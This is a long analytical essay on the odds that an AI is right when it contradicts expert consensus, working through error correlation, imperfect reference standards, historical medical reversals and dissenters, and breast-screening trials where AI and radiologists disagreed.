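If an AI gets 95% of questions right and the experts get 90% right, most of the AI's correct answers are ones that the experts also gave. Its chance of being right when the two disagree therefore need not be 95%. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one side is right whenever they disagree, so that chance depends on how often the AI alone is right compared with how often the experts alone are right.

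If the experts and the AI answer 1,000 questions of this kind and their errors are independent, the AI does as well on the questions the experts get wrong as on the others. The experts get 100 questions wrong, and the AI gets 95 of those right. The AI gets 50 wrong, and the experts get 45 of those right. The two sides therefore disagree on 140 questions, and the AI is right on 95 of them, or 68%.

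More generally, if the AI is right with probability *a* and the experts with probability *h*, the AI alone is right with probability a(1 − h) and the experts alone with probability h(1 − a). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the AI is right when they disagree:

[a / (1 − a)] / [h / (1 − h)]

These are the AI's odds of being right divided by the experts' odds. In the example, the AI's odds are 19 to 1 and the experts' are 9 to 1, so the result is about 2.1 to 1, or a probability of 68%.

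Suppose the same AI contradicts a consensus that is right 99% of the time. The consensus has odds of 99 to 1 of being right, compared with 19 to 1 for the AI. When the two disagree, the odds that the AI is right are therefore 19 to 99, or a probability of about 16%.

The formula also averages over the two ways the AI and the experts can disagree. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a blood clot, and that the AI is right 95% of the time and the experts 90% of the time, whether or not there is a clot. The AI will flag 500 scans that the experts call normal, and 95 of those patients will have a clot. It will clear 900 scans on which the experts see a clot, and 855 of those patients will not have one. So the AI is right in 19% of the disagreements when only it sees a clot, and in 95% when only the experts do. The average is still 68%, but a doctor who applied that figure to a scan flagged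 only by the AI would greatly overestimate the chance of a clot.

### Errors that both sides make

In practice, an AI's errors are rarely independent of the experts' errors. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses a version of the independence assumption as a baseline, but describes it as an idealised setting in which neither side sees the other's answer first. Even then, a blurred image can mislead both sides, and an AI that learned from experts' labels may have learned their mistakes.

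If both sides are wrong together with probability *c*, the AI alone is right with probability (1 − h) − c, and the experts alone with probability (1 − a) − c. With accuracies of 95% and 90%, 1,000 yes-or-no questions give these results:

| Both wrong | Only the AI right | Only the experts right | AI's share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (independent errors) | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 20 | 80 | 30 | 73% |
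| 40 | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |

The more errors the AI and the experts share, the more often the more accurate side is right when they disagree. Each additional shared error removes one disagreement in which the AI was right and one in which the experts were right. If the AI makes 50 fewer errors than the experts, it is still right in 50 more disagreements than they are, but there are fewer disagreements, so that difference of 50 is a larger share of the total. The same effect helps the experts when they are more accurate. If a consensus makes ten errors in 1,000 cases and the AI shares eight of them, the AI is right in two of 44 disagreements, or 5%, compared with 16% if their errors were independent.

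You can also do the calculation without knowing *c*. If the two sides disagree on a share *d* of the questions, the AI is right in ½ + (*a* − *h*)/(2*d*) of the disagreements. With a five-point lead, that is 68% if they disagree on 14% of questions and 86% if they disagree on 7%. You can count disagreements without knowing the right answers, but you still need values for *a* and *h*.

Two recent experiments measured how much human and AI errors overlap, though with paid online participants instead of experts. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people's majority answers with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model was right on 68.9% of questions and the people on 49.9%. Only the people were right on 8.9%, which implies that only the model was right on 27.9%. So when exactly one side was right, it was the model 76%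 of the time. If their errors had been independent, it would have been 69%.

In the other experiment, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that committees of three raters and Anthropic's Sonnet model were both wrong on 22% of questions, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent. But the committees were almost as accurate as the model (62.5% against 65.3%), so the overlap hardly affected how often the model was the one that was right when exactly one side was. It was right in 55% of those cases, compared with 53% if errors had been independent. The overlap grew when people saw the AI's suggestions first. Committees working alone were right on 37% of the questions the model got wrong, but those that saw an AI's three best answers were right on only 21%.

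Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. In the table's first row, the two sides agree 860 times and are wrong in five of them, while in the third row they agree 930 times and are wrong in 40. A second AI may not be much of a check either, since Shi and colleagues found that two AI models' errors correlated more strongly with each other (0.60) than with people's errors (0.41).

When a question has many possible answers, two sides can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose an AI names the right disease in 60% of difficult cases and a panel of specialists does so in 50%. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that they never give the same wrong diagnosis. In 100 cases, they agree on 30 and are right each time. Of the 70 disagreements, the AI is right in 30, the panel in 20 and neither in 20. The AI is therefore more likely to be right than the panel when they disagree, but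 it is still wrong in most of those cases. Someone who knows only that the two sides disagree should seriously consider that both may be wrong.

### Harder cases than average

Disagreements are not a random sample of cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in which pathologists reached 75% agreement on breast biopsies overall but only 48% on borderline ones. An AI and the experts are also most likely to differ on hard cases, so the formula should use their accuracy on those cases.

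Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are unusual. The AI is right on 99% of the 900 ordinary cases, and the experts on 91%. The AI is right on 60% of the unusual cases, and the experts on 80%. Overall, the AI is about 95% accurate and the experts about 90%. If errors are independent within each group, the unusual cases produce a third of all disagreements, and the AI is right in only 27% of those. It is right in 91% of disagreements about ordinary cases. Someone who knew only the overall accuracies would side with the AI in both kinds of disagreement.

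Independence between the AI's errors and the experts' is also less plausible on hard cases. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) defends the assumption for easy cases, where people make few, mostly random mistakes. On a hard case, both the AI and the experts may well mistake a rare disease for a common one it resembles.

An AI's stated confidence could help because it applies to the specific case. If the AI has been right in 99% of similar cases in which it stated 0.99, you can use 0.99 for *a*, which gives the AI an even chance of being right when it disagrees with a consensus that is right 99% of the time. If the AI has been right in only 80% of those cases, its chance is 4%.

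Confidence is often least informative on hard questions. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) measured the chance that a language model's confidence score was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. A figure of 0.5 means the scores are useless for telling the two apart. On a medical test where a model got 72% of questions right, the figure was 0.78. On a much harder test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 41% right and the figure was also 0.41, so its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence scores than its right ones.

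Good average calibration can hide overconfidence on hard cases. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that language models are most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was slightly underconfident overall. But in moderate cases with conflicting signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression, its average confidence was 73% and it was right in four of nine trials. Nine trials is a very small sample, but averaging them with easier cases would have hidden even a much larger failure of this kind.

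Knowing that both sides are well calibrated would not tell us who is right either. Suppose we want a rule for combining calibrated advisers that never does worse than the least accurate of them, whatever the pattern of their errors. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that any such rule must essentially always follow the same adviser, except when another is completely certain. To do better, we need to know how the advisers' errors occur together.

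### When the experts write the answer key

All these calculations assume that someone knows the right answers. If expert opinion is the reference standard, *h* is 1 by definition, and the AI counts as wrong in every disagreement. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five specialists discussed 110 images until they agreed on the most probable diagnosis for each. ChatGPT's diagnosis counted as correct only if it matched theirs, so a correct diagnosis that all five specialists had missed would have counted as an error.

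The circularity can also favour the AI. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a study of software that reads X-rays of cats and dogs. The study treated the majority opinion as the right answer but included the software's readings when working out the majority, so those readings influenced the standard used to judge them.

Even a mostly correct expert answer key can rank a worse AI above a better one. If the key is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, a perfect AI will score 90%, while an AI that copies every expert mistake will score 100%. An AI that is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of the experts', will score 86%. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* warns that an imperfect reference test can make a correct diagnosis look false. As partial remedies, it mentions combining several imperfect tests into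 one standard and using latent-class models, which estimate the unknown truth from the pattern of results across tests. These models need an assumption about whether the tests share errors, and whether they do is often unknown.

Errors in an answer key are most common where models disagree with it. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) checked the original labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by object, against a later relabelling by people. Overall, 11% of the original labels were wrong, but among the images where 66 image-recognition models all contradicted the label, 61% of the labels were wrong. So an answer key that is right 89% of the time can still be wrong in most cases where every model contradicts it. A wrong label doesn't make any particular model right, though for 71% of these images at least one of the 66 named something that was in the photograph.

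Medical labels can have similar faults. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) compared existing labels for chest CT scans with new ones that GPT-5.4 derived from the radiologists' written reports. The two sets matched 96.4% of the time. When radiologists reviewed a sample of the conflicts, they sided with GPT-5.4 in 72 of 97 cases. They also sided with it in 91 of 99 cases from a separate sample about enlarged lymph nodes.

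Sometimes no standard better than experts' labels is available. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months observing how managers at a US hospital evaluated five AI tools. Every tool had scored well against experts' labels, but none met expectations when the hospital tried it. One tool estimated bone age from an X-ray of a child's hand. Further testing can do little to establish the true bone age, and a radiologist may read the same image differently on another day.

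### The same data, 66% or 100%

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, show how little agreement with clinicians can establish. They reanalyse data from HealthBench, an OpenAI test of how well language models answer health questions. In HealthBench, another model, GPT-4.1, grades the answers, and OpenAI's researchers had concluded that its grades agreed with clinicians' at the level of clinicians themselves. Kaul and Khurshid look at 5,105 examples in which the grader had to decide whether an answer was free of factual errors. GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had labelled each one:

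| GPT-4.1 | Two clinicians | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | Both: no errors | 3,175 |
| No errors | Split | 1,050 |
| No errors | Both: errors | 246 |
| Errors | Both: no errors | 221 |
| Errors | Split | 208 |
| Errors | Both: errors | 205 |

All three agreed on 3,380 examples, or 66.2%. If they were right about those and GPT-4.1 was wrong about all the others, GPT-4.1 would be 66.2% accurate and the clinicians 87.6%. If GPT-4.1 was instead right every time, it would be 100% accurate and the clinicians 78.5%. The data don't rule out either possibility, because the only evidence about the right labels is the labels that the three gave.

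Neither extreme is likely, and GPT-4.1's overall accuracy could even be below 66.2%, because it and both clinicians could be wrong together. GPT-4.1 contradicted both clinicians in only 467 examples. Its accuracy in those examples could be anything from 0% to 100%, even though it agreed with clinicians as well as they agreed with each other. Most of the uncertainty about its overall accuracy comes from the 1,258 examples where the clinicians disagreed with each other and there was therefore no shared expert view to contradict.

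Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases across the whole HealthBench grading dataset. Excluding a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce this disagreement, because differences between individuals explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Missing context and ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, so fuller case descriptions might prevent some of it. But these factors also explained only a small part of the disagreement.

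When experts disagree, an AI's score depends on whose judgment it is scored against. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), one oncologist agreed with a cancer benchmark's labels on all 50 cases reviewed, and another agreed on only 34. An AI that gave the same answers as the second oncologist would have scored 68% on those cases. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), two independent clinicians judged whether 50 AI answers dealt appropriately with missing information. One accepted 52% of the answers and the other 70%.

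A panel's judgement is not always a reliable standard for deciding who is right. In *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how urgently patients need care, a physician reviewed the 20 most ambiguous cases and agreed with the panel's median judgement in six and with GPT-5.4's in ten. One reviewer and 20 cases are too few to show that GPT-5.4 was better, but the result suggests that the panel's answer was a poor standard for those cases. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases on which clinicians agree and cases on which they split. They also recommend checking whether other defensible labels would change the conclusion, as they clearly could in the HealthBench example.

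### A fair umpire

Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, propose a way to compare a new test with an established one when there is no perfect standard to check them against. Investigators should concentrate on the cases where the two tests disagree and use a third measure, a "fair umpire", to decide between them. The umpire can make mistakes, as long as it has some ability to distinguish sick patients from healthy ones and isn't biased towards either test. It could be another kind of test, the later course of the illness or the patient's response to treatment.

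The umpire doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose an AI is right in 70 of 100 disagreements, and the umpire gives the correct verdict 80% of the time, whichever side is right. It will support the AI in 56 of those 70 cases and, by mistake, in six of the other 30, for a total of 62. The AI is still ahead, but its lead looks smaller than it is. If you know the umpire is 80% accurate, you can also recover the true figure: (62 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 70%.

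A biased method of settling disagreements is much more harmful than one that is merely unreliable. A second panel of specialists with the same training may repeat the first panel's mistakes. Later outcomes can also be biased. If doctors treat the clots they diagnose but not the ones that only the AI flags, treatment may prevent the complications that would have shown the doctors were right.

Investigators who check only the disagreements can learn which side is usually right in them, but they will overestimate how accurate both sides are overall. If the AI and the experts give the same wrong answer in 40 of 1,000 cases, nobody will recheck those 40. An AI that is right 95% of the time will then appear to be right 99% of the time, and experts who are right 90% of the time will appear to be right 94%. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that investigators also have auditors who don't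 know the AI's verdict review a random sample of the cases on which both sides agreed.

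## How often has an expert consensus been wrong, and its critics right?

The more reliable a consensus is, the less likely an AI that contradicts it is to be right, so it matters how often consensuses of the relevant kind have been wrong. But experts can be wrong fairly often without their critics being right, because a critic who rejects one false answer may replace it with another.

Suppose specialists agree on the causes of 1,000 diseases and are mistaken about 100 of them. For each disease, one dissenter proposes a different cause. If the dissenter always has ten plausible rivals to choose from and picks one at random, and one of the ten is right whenever the specialists are wrong, the dissenters will be right about ten diseases:

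10% (the consensus is wrong) × 10% (the dissenter picks the right rival) = 1%.

The critics would have been right about 100 if they had claimed only that the specialists were mistaken. So an AI that only denies what the experts believe is more likely to be right than one that also proposes an alternative.

Dissenters don't usually choose at random which consensus to dispute. If they mostly dispute weakly supported ones, perhaps 30% of those they dispute are wrong, which raises the result to 3%.

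### Medical practices that failed a trial

Medicine offers some of the best counts of expert error, because investigators sometimes test treatments that doctors already use. Prasad and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, reviewed every original article the New England Journal of Medicine published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) found it no better than a lesser therapy, which Prasad and colleagues call a reversal. Another 138 reaffirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

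Later counts found lower shares. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals in 3,017 trials. Only 1,644 of those trials tested an established practice, so about 24% of the practices failed. *The frequency of medical reversals* found 64 reversals in 495 such trials (13%) in leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

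One of the 396 reversals concerns thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended for preventing blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of 2,527 stroke patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings developed a clot in a deep vein, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't. Adverse events were more common with the stockings (5% versus 1%).

Other reversals are less clear. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also include a trial of annual mammograms for women in their forties. Women offered screening had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, but the statistical uncertainty ranged from 34% fewer to 4% more, so the trial did not establish a benefit or rule one out. Systematic reviews, which pool the evidence from many studies, confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals. If only those count, the share falls from 24% to 13%.

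None of these figures measures the error rate of medicine as a whole. Investigators seldom test practices that nobody doubts, and no ethics committee would let them withhold insulin from children with type 1 diabetes to see whether it works. The counts therefore largely omit the practices that doctors have most reason to trust. They also omit many doubtful practices that nobody has tested yet. Herrera-Perez and colleagues add that editors' choices about what to publish may have affected their list.

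A common practice is also weaker than a scientific consensus. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if it appeared in guidelines or if they could show that people used it outside trials. Their list includes fitness trackers for losing weight and vitamin A for newborns in Africa, although the World Health Organization had said there was too little evidence for a recommendation on vitamin A. Even official guidelines often rest on little evidence. According to *The reversal of cardiology practices*, only 11% of American heart guidelines had the best grade of evidence, and 48% had the lowest. Doctors have to treat patients before the evidence is complete, and many would admit they aren't sure a treatment works, so a trial that later finds no benefit corrects a habit more than a firm belief.

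### The bacteria in the stomach

Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, the most famous medical dissenters of recent times, contradicted a firm belief about what causes ulcers. For most of the 20th century, doctors thought stomach acid caused them, perhaps with help from stress or smoking, and treated them by reducing the acid. In 1979 Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed spiral bacteria in samples of stomach tissue. Marshall, a trainee doctor, joined him two years later, and in 1982 they examined 100 patients. They found the bacteria in all 13 patients with an ulcer of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine, and in 80% of those with a stomach ulcer.

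*The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005) reports that the Gastroenterological Society of Australia turned down a talk on the preliminary results, and that the editor of The Lancet had trouble finding reviewers who agreed that the paper was important. He published it anyway in 1984. Marshall, frustrated, swallowed a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining.

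This experiment proved less than people often suppose. Thagard (1997) points out in *Ulcers and Bacteria II* that Marshall was cured before an ulcer could develop, and that in the mid-1980s there was still little evidence that the bacteria caused ulcers. Better evidence came in 1988, from a trial with 100 infected ulcer patients. After ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92% of the patients who no longer had detectable bacteria and in 61% of those who did. Other groups ran similar trials. In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health concluded that infected ulcer patients should get antibiotics, and in 2005 Marshall and Warren received the Nobel Prize.

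The specialists were wrong to leave bacteria out of their theory, but it was reasonable for them to hesitate in 1984. According to the medical blog Science-Based Medicine, treatments against acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo, although the ulcers typically came back once treatment stopped. It took only about ten years from the Lancet paper for a panel of experts to side with the dissenters.

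### The dissenters nobody remembers

Other people had blamed bacteria for peptic ulcers long before Marshall and Warren. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) describes two of them. Early in the 20th century, Turck suspected *Bacillus coli*, but nobody could reproduce his findings. Edward Rosenow then suspected streptococci that spread from the teeth, tonsils and sinuses, and recommended surgery to remove the sources of infection. Later researchers couldn't replicate his results either. Both men were right that bacteria were involved, but a patient who followed Rosenow's advice would have had an unnecessary operation. Others blamed inherited weakness, anatomy or suppressed desires. When a consensus has this many rival explanations, most of its critics must be wrong even if the consensus is wrong too.

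According to Science-Based Medicine, the Greek general practitioner John Lykoudis began treating ulcers with a combination of antibiotics in 1958 and eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. The Journal of the American Medical Association rejected his paper, the Greek authorities refused to approve his pill, and a disciplinary committee fined him. He proposed a trial in which 50 patients would get his treatment and 50 the usual one, but nobody ran it. He had never identified the bacteria responsible, and his notes didn't record how each patient fared.

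At the time, Lykoudis would have been hard to tell from a quack. The blog compares him with Nicholas Gonzalez, who promoted an alternative regimen and, like Lykoudis, relied on testimonials, treated some patients for free and pleaded for a proper test. It also mentions that people have proposed infectious causes for many other poorly understood diseases, including osteoarthritis and rheumatoid arthritis, but haven't proved them. Someone who believed every doctor with a bacterial theory would have been right about ulcers but wrong about many other diseases.

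People remember Marshall and Semmelweis because they turned out to be right, while most dissenters who were wrong are forgotten, so the total number of dissenters is unknown. If ten of 1,000 dissenters are vindicated and popular books describe only those ten, readers will think dissenters are usually right. To estimate the real proportion, someone would have to list the claims that specialists rejected at a certain date, before knowing which would succeed, and follow all of them.

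Prasad and colleagues' data are only weak evidence of how often critics of a consensus are right. Of 981 articles that tested a new practice, 756 (77%) found it better than the standard of care. But the proponents of these practices had already persuaded someone to fund a study and a leading journal to publish it, which Lykoudis never managed. A new drug can also be better than an old one even if nobody was wrong about the old one.

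### A graveyard of theories

Philosophers have debated a similar question about whole scientific theories. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, disputes that a theory's success is good evidence that it is at least approximately true. He lists a dozen once-successful theories whose central concepts, as far as anyone can now tell, don't correspond to anything real. Those concepts include phlogiston (a substance that burning was supposed to release), caloric (a fluid that was supposed to be heat) and the ether that was supposed to carry light. He guesses that one could find half a dozen such theories for every successful past theory whose central concepts have survived. If that is typical, today's theories will probably fail too. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction.

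The six-to-one ratio is only a guess, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* questions how anyone could count theories. The entry also objects that the argument ignores the evidence for current theories, and so treats the evidence for modern physiology as no better than the evidence for the four humours.

Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, tried to replace Laudan's hand-picked list of abandoned theories with a random sample. He searched three Oxford reference works on chemistry, physics and the history of science, and drew 40 entities or concepts that scientists had proposed. Scientists still accept 32 of them, have abandoned three and are debating five. But modern reference works give more space to ideas that survived, so the sample probably makes science look more reliable than it was. Mizrahi also cites Fahrbach's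 finding that scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than 100 years ago, when they had done only about 5% of all scientific work to date. That makes the list a poor guide to modern science, though recent theories have also had less time to fail.

When a theory fails, much of what people used it for may survive. Fresnel believed in the ether, which physicists later abandoned, but his equations for how much light a surface reflects reappeared in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. An AI is therefore challenging something much more secure when it contradicts Fresnel's equations than when it contradicts a theory of what light ultimately is.

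Vickers (2022) argues in *What is future-proof science?* that outsiders can identify lasting claims without examining the scientific evidence. At least 95% of the relevant scientific community must be willing to call the claim a scientific fact, and that community must be large, international and diverse. He says no claim that met these criteria has ever been overturned. His examples include the claims that humans evolved from fish and that the Milky Way is a spiral galaxy.

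It is hard to tell whether past communities met Vickers's criteria. Laudan mentions that geology was a successful science between 1920 and 1960, even though geologists were fundamentally mistaken about how the Earth's crust moves. Vickers has to hold that their belief in stationary continents never met his criteria. He excludes confident 19th-century physicists partly because nearly all of them were well-off white men. That may be fair, but if people judge a community's diversity after learning it was wrong, they can explain away any counterexample.

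Even if 100 unrelated claims had met the criteria and none had failed, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, since at that rate there would be a 5% chance of no failures (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An AI that denied that humans evolved from fish would still almost certainly be wrong. But the criteria don't help with most of the questions on which a doctor and an AI are likely to disagree, because specialists wouldn't call the answers to those questions established facts.

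### When agreement is worth a lot

Vickers asks for diversity because people who share a background may share mistakes. Suppose a number of experts estimate some quantity, each equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. The average of *n* such estimates is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With a correlation of only 0.1, ten experts are worth about five independent ones, 100 are worth nine, and 1,000 are worth 9.9. No number of experts would be worth more than ten.

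Agreement among experts who copy each other may be even weaker evidence. Suppose 100 doctors announce in turn which of two equally likely diagnoses they favour, each having heard the earlier announcements. Each also has private evidence that points to the right diagnosis 70% of the time. If the first two agree, the third should follow them even if her own evidence points the other way, because it is two against one. The same is true for everyone after her. All 100 then agree, but only two have contributed any evidence, and the shared diagnosis is right about 84% of the time. If all 100 had judged separately, the majority would have been right more than 99.99% of the time. An outsider who sees only the final vote can't tell whether the doctors judged separately or followed the first two.

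Social pressure can have the same effect. Hawks's *Consilience, convergence, and consensus* describes Sheila Jasanoff's research on how scientists negotiate which views count as legitimate, sometimes with little connection to a steady accumulation of evidence.

Researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial theory of ulcers by 1954, according to Radomski and colleagues' analysis of the English-language literature from the preceding decade. That year, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, using a method unsuitable for detecting the spiral kind. His study is usually blamed for the theory's 30 years of neglect, and philosophers have often used the case as an example of a field that followed one bad study. The study may have discouraged a few people, but it can't have been the main cause.

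Heart surgery is a better example of shared evidence. In the 1990s, observational studies linked bypass operations on a beating heart with better early results, and the technique became popular again. Surgeons who relied on these studies all assumed that the patients who got this operation were comparable with those who got the other kind of bypass. When investigators assigned the operation at random, one trial found 28% more deaths after five years with the beating-heart method, and a larger trial found no real difference. A poll of surgeons in the 1990s would have shown how many trusted the observational studies, but it wouldn't have tested their shared assumption.

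The later consensus on ulcers had much better support. Microbiologists had grown the bacteria, and patients in separate trials had recovered once the bacteria were gone. The 1994 panel of 14 people who hadn't taken sides heard 22 speakers, including sceptics. A single flawed method could hardly have produced all these results. The earlier belief that acid caused ulcers had relied heavily on the success of acid-reducing treatments, which would have worked whether or not bacteria were also involved.

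### When the dissenter is a machine

These records suggest very different values for *h*, the probability that the experts are right. For treatments of the kind that investigators have chosen to test, the three counts imply that *h* is between about 0.6 and 0.87. For a claim that has survived open criticism and has several independent kinds of evidence behind it, *h* is probably above 0.99. All these figures may be too high, because they reflect only the errors that somebody discovered. If an AI can detect mistakes that people can't, it may find more errors than the historical record suggests.

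The record of human dissenters is a poor guide to how often an AI will be right. Marshall disputed one consensus and spent years on it. Few specialists would risk their reputations that way unless they thought they had a strong case, though some are merely stubborn. An AI has no reputation to lose and may contradict experts thousands of times. Suppose an AI reviews 100,000 conclusions, of which 100 are wrong. If it catches 60 of the errors and wrongly rejects 1% of the sound conclusions, it will produce 60 correct objections and 999 mistaken ones, so about 6% of its objections will be right. If its developer then publicises only the best ten, the public will get the impression that the AI is always right when it disagrees with experts.

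An AI has often learned from what the experts wrote, so when it disagrees with them, the reason may more often be a gap in its training than new evidence.

The most relevant comparison is therefore with the same AI system's earlier objections to similar expert conclusions. Nobody kept a list of all the doctors who had theories about ulcers, but a hospital can record every case in which its software contradicted the specialists, including the false alarms, and later check what was wrong with the patient.

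## Who has been right when AI and doctors disagreed?

Breast screening has produced some of the best records of who was right when AI and doctors disagreed. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), so screening centres already have a procedure for disagreements. A biopsy or time usually shows which women had cancer.

ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022, added an AI as a third reader. In the design that Dembrower and Strand (2023) describe, none of the three readers knew the others' verdicts. If any of them flagged a mammogram, a panel of two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. In 2025 the researchers published an analysis of 54,991 women, in which they sorted the mammograms by who had flagged them. Two reports in the radiology press, AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography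 AI software?* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, give the main figures, from which the last column follows:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flags | Recalls | Cancers | Cancers per recall | Cancers per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 1,886 | 86 | 19 | 22% | 1.0% |
| Only one radiologist | 1,858 | 263 | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
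| Both radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 360 | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 | 61 | 25% | 9.7% |

Among recalled women, those whom only the AI had flagged were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those whom only one radiologist had flagged. But this doesn't make the AI's flags six times as good. The panel recalled 14.2% of the women in the radiologist's group and only 4.6% of those in the AI's group, the ones whose flags it found most convincing. To compare the flags themselves, you have to multiply the share of women recalled by the share of those who had cancer:

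- Only the AI: 0.046 × 0.22 ≈ 0.010
- Only one radiologist: 0.142 × 0.034 ≈ 0.005

The gap is now about twofold, but even that is uncertain because the two groups had only 28 cancers between them. Chance alone would split that many at least as unevenly as 19 to 9 about 9% of the time. The gap is smaller for invasive cancers, which have grown into the surrounding tissue. Roughly 0.6% of those flagged in the AI's group and 0.4% in the radiologist's had one, although among the women recalled the figures were 13% and 3.1%.

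### The women nobody recalled

The panel sent home 1,800 of the women whom only the AI had flagged and 1,595 of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. These women had no biopsy, so nobody knew how many had cancer. The yields of 1.0% and 0.5% are therefore minimums. Statisticians call this problem verification bias. Investigators learn the truth only about the cases that somebody followed up, and the decision to follow up depended on the same verdicts the investigators want to evaluate.

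The missing outcomes could reverse the result. The two yields would be equal only if the panel had missed about ten more cancers in the radiologist's group than in the AI's, which seems unlikely because it found only nine in the radiologist's group. It would also be wrong to assume that cancer was as common among the women sent home as among those recalled. If 22% of all 1,886 women in the AI's group had cancer, that would be about 415 cancers, but the whole trial had found only 269 in 55,581 women, according to AuntMinnie.

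The number of cancers the panel missed depends partly on why it dismissed so many of the AI's flags. The researchers suspect that radiologists trusted a colleague's flag more than the software's. They also acknowledge that the AI may have flagged signs that are less obvious to radiologists. The panel did recall a 55-year-old woman whose mammogram only the AI had flagged, and she had a 9 mm invasive cancer that had already spread to a lymph node. If the panel dismissed many flags like hers, the AI's true yield is much higher than 1.0%.

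Investigators can find out who was right by waiting for interval cancers, which are found between screenings in women who were told their mammograms were normal. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, avoided the wait by using old mammograms, mostly from 2016, of 45,602 women from two London screening centres. They combined the original first reader's verdict with that of an AI from Google, where some of the researchers work. A pair of specialist readers decided any case that needed a decision under the centre's rules. The women's records covered the next 39 months, so the researchers could check the AI's flags even when the pair had dismissed them.

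The pairs overruled the AI's flags 2,400 times. The AI was right in 93 of these cases, or about 4%.

The figure of 93 cancers depends on how long the researchers waited. The original screening found 13, and another 28 were interval cancers, for a total of 41. The other 52 were found only at the next screening, about three years later. Some of those 52 may have been too small to see on the first mammogram, or may not have existed yet. If so, the AI was wrong about what those images showed, even though the women later developed cancer.

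The AI had also often marked the wrong place. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked only healthy tissue. It was right to flag the woman, but a doctor who looked where it pointed would have found nothing. Radiologists who dismissed such a flag made a reasonable judgement about the spot they were shown.

The pairs also dismissed some cases that later turned out to be cancer. Before their review, the AI or the first reader had flagged about a third of the interval and next-round cancers, compared with about 14% for two human readers. After the review, the figures were about 8% and 6%. The pairs had removed thousands of false alarms, but also most of the AI's advantage in finding cancer early.

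### Which side says "cancer"

The AI lost nearly all of the disputes in London, but it did much better in a German study. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes 260,739 women whose mammograms were read by at least one radiologist using AI-supported software. Some of the authors work for Vara, which makes the software. If a radiologist called a mammogram normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the software displayed an alert prompting the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Another 8,032 mammograms went to a panel because a radiologist was suspicious, although the AI had tagged them as normal. The panels recalled 1,905 of these women, and 20 had cancer.

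The next table counts only the women whose outcomes are known:

| Dispute | Known outcomes | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| London: AI flagged, pair overruled it | 2,400 | 4% |
| Stockholm: only the AI flagged | 86 | 22% |
| Germany: AI alert after a radiologist's "normal" | 541 | 38% |
| Stockholm: both radiologists flagged, AI did not | 360 | 97.5% |
| Germany: AI "normal", radiologist suspicious | 1,905 | 99% |

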